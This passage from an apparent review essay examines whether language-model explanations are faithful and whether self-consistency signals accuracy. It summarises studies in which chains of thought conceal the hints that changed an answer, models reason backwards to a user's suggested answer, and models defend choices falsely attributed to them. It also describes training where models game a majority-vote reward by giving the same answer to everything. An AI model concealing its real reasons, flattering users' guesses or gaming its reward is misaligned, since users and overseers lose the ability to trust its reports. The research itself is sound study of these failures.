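They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its method for adding because that method produced the right numbers. A person who learns arithmetic at school usually learns the method and its description together.

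In another test, the unfaithful steps led to a wrong number. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.755 (in radians). The features showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's steps changed to match it. But on a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, it calculated 8 whatever the user suggested. A user who mentions her own guess and then reads steps that confirm it may therefore have learned nothing, especially if the calculation is too hard for the model.

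These are selected examples, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that a sensible explanation can be unfaithful, but not how often that happens.

### Causes that explanations leave out

Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model, by adding a known influence to the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that wrote a *chain of thought*, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In some prompts, the correct option in every worked example was A. In others, the user suggested an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), such features systematically changed the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

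Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the effect with the question of what 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals. Without a suggestion, the model works out the product and answers 6. If the prompt suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. They object that we shouldn't expect a model to mention a biasing feature if it doesn't recognise it, which may be the case. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but the explanation misleads the user whether or not the model recognises the feature.

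*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper summarised by Young, describes a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

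Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

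Hints in the form of text changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
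| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by accessing the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The hint that models acknowledged least often was a false report of their own earlier answer. If a user mentions what the assistant told her last time, the assistant may repeat that answer only because she mentioned it, and may not say so in its explanation. The 35.5 percent acknowledgment rate could be somewhat too low, though, because this hint changed only 650 answers, and some of those might have changed by chance if Young had simply repeated the question.

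The overall rate also depends on the judge. A second procedure, which used keywords and a panel of three other models, gave a rate of 82.6 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. Young's main figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's. The difference may be due to more explicit hints, looser judging or an update to the model.

Users often read only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint about 87.5 percent of the time and the final answer only 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to mention the hint again. Still, users can learn more about what influenced an answer from the chain of thought, if the assistant shows it.

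An answer can be correct even if the model's explanation omits something that influenced it. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

Explanations can be unfaithful even if nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. A user can try this test with any comparison, and she doesn't need to know the right answer to see that two "yes" replies contradict each other.

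A model that explains its mistakes well may still make many of them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify which text a teenager had written, then explained their errors after learning the correct answers. DeepSeek V4 explained its errors most fluently, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. When it made its choices in separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models and the highest stated confidence.

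### Predicting the answers to related questions

If an explanation describes how a model reaches its answers, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 said it was not.

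To measure how often this happens, they had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. People then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could use common sense to fill gaps, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. Finally, the researchers put the related questions to the model and calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{related questions that the model answers as predicted}}{\text{related questions for which the explanation implies an answer}}.$$

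On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference, although an explanation that comes first can influence the answer.

Chen and colleagues also made the models explain the wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. So a model can explain an answer it would normally reject, but the explanation is a poor guide to its other answers. A reader probably couldn't have spotted the imprecise explanations by how convincing they were, since in a separate test of normal explanations, the correlation between precision and people's ratings of plausibility was only 0.012.

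The woman could use the same idea. If the assistant explains "Appalachia" by saying that *Fallout 76* is the newest game in the series, it should name *Fallout 76* when she asks in a new conversation which game is the newest. If it names another game, at least one of its replies needs checking. But a match doesn't prove that *Fallout 76* is the newest, because a model that consistently relies on a false claim can have perfect precision.

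High precision can also be misleading if readers could have predicted the answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having other models predict each answer with and without the explanation. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieves:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

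If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, the model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and predictor models had to predict its judgment of a patient who differed in one or two details. Seeing the model's explanation improved these predictions by 11 to 37 percent, depending on the model being explained. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used people as well as models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues report that its findings were also positive.

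Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5 and 15 percent were so misleading that all five predictor models gave the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it shouldn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

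Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation produced a larger gain, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference was small. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. In all five model families, other models' explanations produced at least 88 percent of the gain from a model's own. Explanations therefore seem to help mostly by giving a sensible account of how one would judge such a case, which another model can also give.

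### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but the tests only compare outputs. Different processes can produce the same outputs, and the parts of a model that produce an answer may not be the parts that produce its explanation. They consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

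They ran eight of the tests, including a new one of their own, on 11 open models and five tasks to show how little the tests have in common. One test inserts a word into the question and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Another puts a mistake into the chain of thought and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. A third rewords the chain of thought, which ought to leave the answer the same, and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes.

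On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1 and 65 percent of Llama 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 0 percent on several tests and 100 percent on others. It hardly ever changes its answer, so it fails every test that requires a change and passes every test that requires stability, regardless of whether its explanations are faithful.

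Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Suppose a question has two important words, with contributions of 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation. The score is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.47,$$

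compared with 1 for identical patterns. They say that this brings the test closer to the model's inner workings, but that it still measures consistency.

Zaman and Srivastava responded by checking whether these tests can identify faithful explanations. They made two versions of a model, one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and one that treats London as the capital. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so the researchers know which explanation is faithful to which version. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the other one. None of the tests beat chance on all four tasks with both models. CC-SHAP gave the faithful explanation a higher score in 94 percent of cases in one setting and 32 percent in another.

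These results support Parcalabescu and Frank's doubts, including those about their own measure. But the models were small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the changes to their knowledge didn't always work. Some tests also scored close to zero because they give each explanation only a pass or a fail, so the two often tied, and a tie counted as a failure.

Others think the tests need better edits. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports that more than half of the edits in existing datasets are weak. It may be sensible for a model to keep its answer after a weak edit, but a test that expects a change will fail it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, while removing every emotional word from a text may not change which emotion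 the model finds in it.

Another kind of test looks inside the model by making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds an asymmetric relationship between these tests and those that edit the written reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps predict the model's behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank could still rightly call this a form of consistency. But an explanation that improves predictions is useful to someone who wants to know what the assistant will do next, even if the model's internal process remains unknown.

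I would add a qualification to the claim that consistency is necessary.

A model can give inconsistent answers across conversations and still explain each one faithfully. It might answer "Appalachia" in one conversation because it took the question to be about *Fallout 76*, and "Boston" in another because it took the question to be about *Fallout 4*. Both explanations are faithful if each names the game the model assumed, even though neither accounts for the other answer.

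### The same conversation or a new one

When a user asks for an explanation in the same conversation, the model can see its earlier answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how strongly an earlier answer can affect later ones. The researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no particular choice existed, and the model's later answers were spread over all ten options. When the researchers wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. Once a model had made a choice of its own, its later preference matched that choice about 99 percent of the time. A later explanation can therefore justify a choice even if the stated reason did not cause it.

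The same applies to an answer that the software picks at random. If "Appalachia" is only the most probable of several answers, chance is part of the reason the user sees it. An explanation that gives only facts about *Fallout 76* leaves that out.

Some models will justify an answer they didn't give. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two responses and give reasons, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always noticed the error, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 called one response "unhelpful and repetitive" in an earlier trial, but praised it as focused and clear when falsely told it had chosen that response.

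Wu then repeated the test with only the model's choice in the conversation, without its reasons. Four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and for DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still almost always noticed that the claim was false. So some models depend on their earlier reasons to recognise their own choice, while others can work it out again from the two responses.

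The number-sequence and puzzle experiments suggested that an explanation is a better test of an answer if the user asks for it in a new conversation without mentioning that answer. For example, a user could ask "Where does the new Fallout game take place, and how can I tell?" This lets the model reach a different answer, unlike "Why does the new Fallout game take place in Appalachia?", which already contains one.

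If the user does show the assistant its earlier answer, presenting that answer as someone else's again helps. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's tendency to stick to a visible answer largely disappeared when they told it that the answer came from another model.

In a new conversation, however, the model has no record of how it produced the earlier answer, so it can give reasons for "Appalachia" but can't report what happened in the first conversation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) therefore asks the model for a more general explanation, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and checks whether that explanation predicts what the model does in other conversations. The model can't adjust its explanation to fit its behaviour, or the reverse, because it produces each without seeing the other.

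### What an explanation adds to an ambiguous answer

"Appalachia" alone doesn't tell the woman which game the assistant means, but the explanation names *Fallout 76*. She can then ask her nephew whether he means that game. Similarly, an assistant that gives the density of Mercury shows which Mercury it means if it adds that mercury is a liquid metal.

The explanation can be useful here even if it isn't faithful. Perhaps the assistant answered "Appalachia" only because the word often appears near "Fallout" in its training text. The woman still learns that the answer is right if her nephew means *Fallout 76*, and she can check that. But she may not learn whether the question has other readings, since an explanation of one answer may never mention *Fallout 4*. She has to ask for those separately.

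An explanation also breaks an answer into claims she can check, though some won't help her. Confirming that the player leaves the shelter in 2102, for example, wouldn't show where the game takes place. The two that matter are that *Fallout 76* takes place in Appalachia and that it is the new game her nephew means. She can look up the first in an encyclopedia, but only he can confirm the second.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how a model reasoned. They suggest that explanations can bring out assumptions and uncertainties, and that different models can supply competing arguments. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This warning is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model's judgement, such as a doctor who can't verify every step of a diagnosis. It is too strict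 for a claim that the user can check, because an encyclopedia entry about *Fallout 76* is equally good evidence however the assistant arrived at its answer.

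## Comparisons between models and the effect of training for consistency

Someone who can't check an assistant's answers could choose an assistant that rarely contradicts itself, which would be a good rule if more consistent models were also more truthful. In Bartsch and colleagues' number-sequence experiment, the most accurate model was also the most consistent, but a newer comparison, on medical advice, found the opposite.

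### Ten models judging their own work

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026), Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig tested a form of cross-context consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to write something with a stated property, then asked the same model in a separate prompt whether the text had that property.

A model first read a benchmark question and named the concept behind it, such as opportunity cost. It then took up to twelve tests. In one, it wrote an example of the concept and later judged whether the example was valid. In another, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new version. In a third, it wrote a right answer with an incomplete explanation and later judged whether the explanation was incomplete. The researchers collected 3,951 results on 491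 concepts.

Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so they rescaled the scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

A model that agrees with itself 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no test scores (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.8. The models accepted 94 percent of their own valid examples but recognised only 46 percent of their own incomplete explanations.

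Mancoridis and Hitzig compared consistency with reliability using 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in conversations with patients. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model discussed anxiety at length and recommended emergency care only if certain symptoms appeared, when it should have given urgent safety instructions. The researchers counted how many of these mistakes each model repeated on each of 49 medical concepts and compared that count with the model's consistency on the same concept, allowing for its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions.

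The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116, so going from chance-level to perfect consistency would multiply the odds of repeating a mistake by about 3. A more realistic difference of 0.2 between two models would multiply the odds by 1.25. If the less consistent model repeated 40 percent of the mistakes, the other would repeat about 45 percent.

### How much the comparison shows

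The link has a p-value of 0.036 when the calculation allows for similarity among results from the same model or on the same concept. But Google discontinued access to Gemini 3 Pro, which appears to leave only nine models in the medical part. With so few models, this kind of calculation tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. A model could fail this test because it writes complete explanations even when told not to, and then correctly calls them complete. Many of the medical mistakes were omissions, so a model with that habit might avoid them too. Thoroughness would then explain both the low consistency and the fewer mistakes.

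Another possible explanation is a tendency to say yes. In ten of the twelve tests, "yes" is the consistent reply, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have judged its answers strictly. It accepted only 39 percent of its own lists of supposedly true attributes, but it always agreed that a list was wrong when it had deliberately put an error in it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a habit of agreeing, and that their study is observational, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

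Within a single model, the link almost disappears (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). A model didn't make noticeably more mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently, so the study gives users no reason to distrust a particular answer for being consistent. The study is better evidence against ranking assistants by consistency, but it is too weak to justify choosing an inconsistent assistant.

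Agreement can be a good sign within each model even if the more consistent model is the worse choice for someone who relies on repetition. Here are two imaginary models with the same accuracy:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 70% |
| Right answers it repeats | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong answers it repeats | 60% | 20% |
| All answers it repeats | 84.5% | 62% |
| Chance that a repeated answer is right | 79% | 90% |

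Model A is more consistent, but it also repeats most of its mistakes, so its repeated answers are less reliable and a user who sees only the fourth row would choose the wrong model.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training can turn a model like B into one like A. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The program usually needs the correct answers to assign rewards. In 2025, several groups used the model's own majority vote instead. *TTRL* (2025) calls this method test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the same questions it has to answer.

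In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, for consistency. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 if it didn't.

At its best, the model trained for consistency was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the right answers. With the third and hardest set, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. It had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

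A model rewarded for consistency can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question, because it then always agrees with itself. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. It received full reward both times because all its attempts gave 0 as the final answer.

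Users are less likely to notice a wrong answer becoming more common than an assistant that answers 0 to everything. When training rewards the majority answer, a model's most probable answer will usually be rewarded and become more common, even if it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if training keeps rewarding a model's most probable answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among the model's answers rose much faster under majority voting than under training with right answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

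### Why the early gains are real

The proof treats each question separately, which makes the early gains hard to explain. If training on majority votes only reinforced the model's most common answer to each question, the model could never become more accurate than its original majority votes. Yet in one experiment from *TTRL*, the accuracy of a model's majority vote on a set of mathematics problems rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent.

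Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by how training on one question affects the model's answers to others. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. The useful adjustments tended to point in a common direction, while those from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out. In the first batch for one model, the combined update made right answers more likely on 82 percent of the 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong.

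The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30 percent of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the training stayed the same. When they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the direction changed completely. They expect self-generated rewards to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. Users are also unlikely to recognise these errors.

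Their measurements come from mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Even there, the model trained on right answers finished ahead.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. This set needed only 1 percent of the training data. Another was to take the votes from the original model, so that the model in training couldn't change its own targets. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also helped. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses reworded versions of each question as an extra check, and its models stayed stable where models trained with ordinary majority voting declined sharply.

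### What the training does to the signal

Training for consistency can make agreement a weaker sign that an answer is right, even when a collapse is prevented. Before training, Model B repeats 80 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4. Suppose training raises its accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, but it then repeats 98 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. Agreement now multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.1.

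| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Chance that a repeated answer is right | 90% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that repetition exposes | 24 of 30 | 2 or 3 of 25 |

The trained model is better for someone who asks once and accepts the answer, but worse for someone who asks twice and looks up any answer that changes, because it now repeats most of its mistakes.

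Something similar happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on a test of only 30 competition problems. Its accuracy didn't collapse, but for nearly every problem it came to give the same response each time, so asking again would reveal almost nothing.

Training on right answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training makes models severely overconfident because the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, not on how sure the model should be. So an agreement test that worked on one version of an assistant may not work as well on the next.

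### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Other consistency training aims to stop irrelevant remarks from changing a model's answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to reduce sycophancy. They first asked a model a plain multiple-choice question and recorded its response. They then added a remark to the question, such as "I like answer A", where A was wrong, and trained the model to give its original response.

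The researchers tested the models on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. "Resisted" is how often a model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and accuracy is how often it answered correctly when the user made no suggestion.

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
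| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

A variant that trained the model to keep its internal activity the same, instead of its words, reduced sycophancy about equally well. Using the model's own responses for training mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4 percent.

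This training can make an assistant's agreement with a user's guess more informative. Gemma 3 27B accepted 32.2 percent of wrong suggestions before training and 20.5 percent afterwards. If it accepted 90 percent of right suggestions both times, its agreement would multiply the odds that the user was right by 2.8 before training and by 4.4 afterwards.

That 90 percent is an assumption, because the reported tests used only wrong suggestions. A model that learns to ignore users' suggestions might also ignore correct ones. The training also teaches the model to repeat its original response whether or not it is correct, so it can make mistakes more stable. Irpan and colleagues note a similar safety risk, that a model that behaves badly on the plain request could learn to do so consistently. So when they trained models to refuse harmful requests, they kept only examples in which the model had refused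 the plain request.

The two kinds of training have different effects because they remove different sources of variation. One stops the woman's assistant from saying "Boston" just because her nephew does, which removes a source of error. The other strengthens whichever answer the assistant already preferred. If that is why it no longer says "Boston", she may have lost her only warning that it was unsure.

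### Asking a different model

A user can also ask an assistant from another company the same question. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake, and different models share more mistakes than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

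*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because they are right, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond that expected of two independent models with the same accuracy, much as Mancoridis and Hitzig did. This extra agreement rose with accuracy, although the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

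*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Differences in method may explain why Tan and colleagues found a lower overlap, only 9.6 percent, between two models' self-consistent errors. They counted every question on which the first model made such an error, including those that the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error consistently, whereas the leaderboards recorded one answer per question. Finally, Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have far more possible wrong answers than the three or nine per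 question on the leaderboards.

Both kinds of result could describe the same two models. Suppose the second model is wrong on 30 percent of the questions that the first keeps getting wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the first in 60 percent of those cases, it shares 18 percent of the first model's errors. If half of these shared errors recur in every sample from the second model, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' definition is 9 percent.

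A second model's agreement is more useful to a user if that model, when asked once, rarely repeats the first model's wrong answers. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and agrees with 85 percent of the first model's right answers. On multiple-choice questions, the two might choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, so the second would repeat 30 percent of the first model's errors. Its agreement would then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.85/0.30, or 2.8. On open questions, two wrong answers might match only 20 percent of the time, so the second model would repeat 10 percent of the errors and its agreement would multiply the odds by 8.5. It is therefore better to ask the second assistant "Where does *Fallout 76* take place?" than "Does *Fallout 76* take place in Appalachia?"

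Disagreement between models can help users find errors that a majority vote misses. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all of them could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6 percent. A user who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would catch nearly all the errors in the majority vote, but might have to look up many questions.

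Having the second model grade the first one's answer is riskier. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent.

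A second assistant can't tell the woman which Fallout game her nephew means either. Both assistants may answer "Appalachia" only because both assume the question is about *Fallout 76*.

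## Studies of users and of assistants in use

The harm done by a repeated wrong answer depends on how people react to it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and in 9 of those 13 the person ended up giving the same wrong answer.

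The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or a step-by-step explanation. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increases was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. The study is tiny, but it suggests that people treat repetition as evidence.

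### When people see a contradiction

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers generated Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and edited them lightly. They took links to sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each reply came with or without an explanation and with or without the links.

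| Theta's reply | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted the wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link.

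Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted a wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, 83.3 percent when it didn't, and about 73 percent when there was no explanation. So a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

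The contradictions arose naturally when ChatGPT wrote the explanations and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers that did.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to right and wrong answers when separate replies can contradict each other. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person gave an answer, then read one, two or three AI-generated passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The table shows how many people switched to the answer that most of their passages gave, among those who had first answered differently.

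| Passages | Switched when the passages' main answer was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A single passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

About 95 percent of people followed the passages when they all agreed, and about 70 percent followed the majority when one disagreed. These rates were about the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so disagreement made people more cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones, at least on this one question and with these small numbers. One participant was confident in an answer because Germany had come up in two of the three passages.

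Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about showing people several replies. After adjusting for the number of correct passages, they found that people who had seen a disagreement did better on a short comprehension test. The effect appeared with two passages but not with three, and the unadjusted scores were about the same with and without disagreement. Several participants said that the conflict had made them stop and think. In the ChatGPT study, one person noticed that the date of Tesla's first car had changed from 2008 to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Disagreement is more useful to people who follow it up in this way than to those who go back to their first guess.

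Many people believe that consistent statements are a sign of honesty and inconsistent ones a sign of lying, according to *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014). *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* calls inconsistency the most commonly cited reason for disbelieving someone, but warns that good liars often just repeat themselves and so may be more consistent than honest people. The thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* found that liars try to keep their statements consistent unless interviewers use special techniques. One such technique is to ask a suspect to draw a place they have already described. This supports Wu and colleagues' comparison with cross-examination, since varying the context is a harder test than repeating the question. But a model that has learned a false fact, unlike a liar, doesn't have to keep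 track of an invented story.

### Why a second chat may not be a fresh test

Unlike researchers who test a model directly, someone using ChatGPT can't control all the text the model receives before it answers. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text around a user's question can include instructions from the company and memories of earlier chats, and that the company doesn't publish all these settings.

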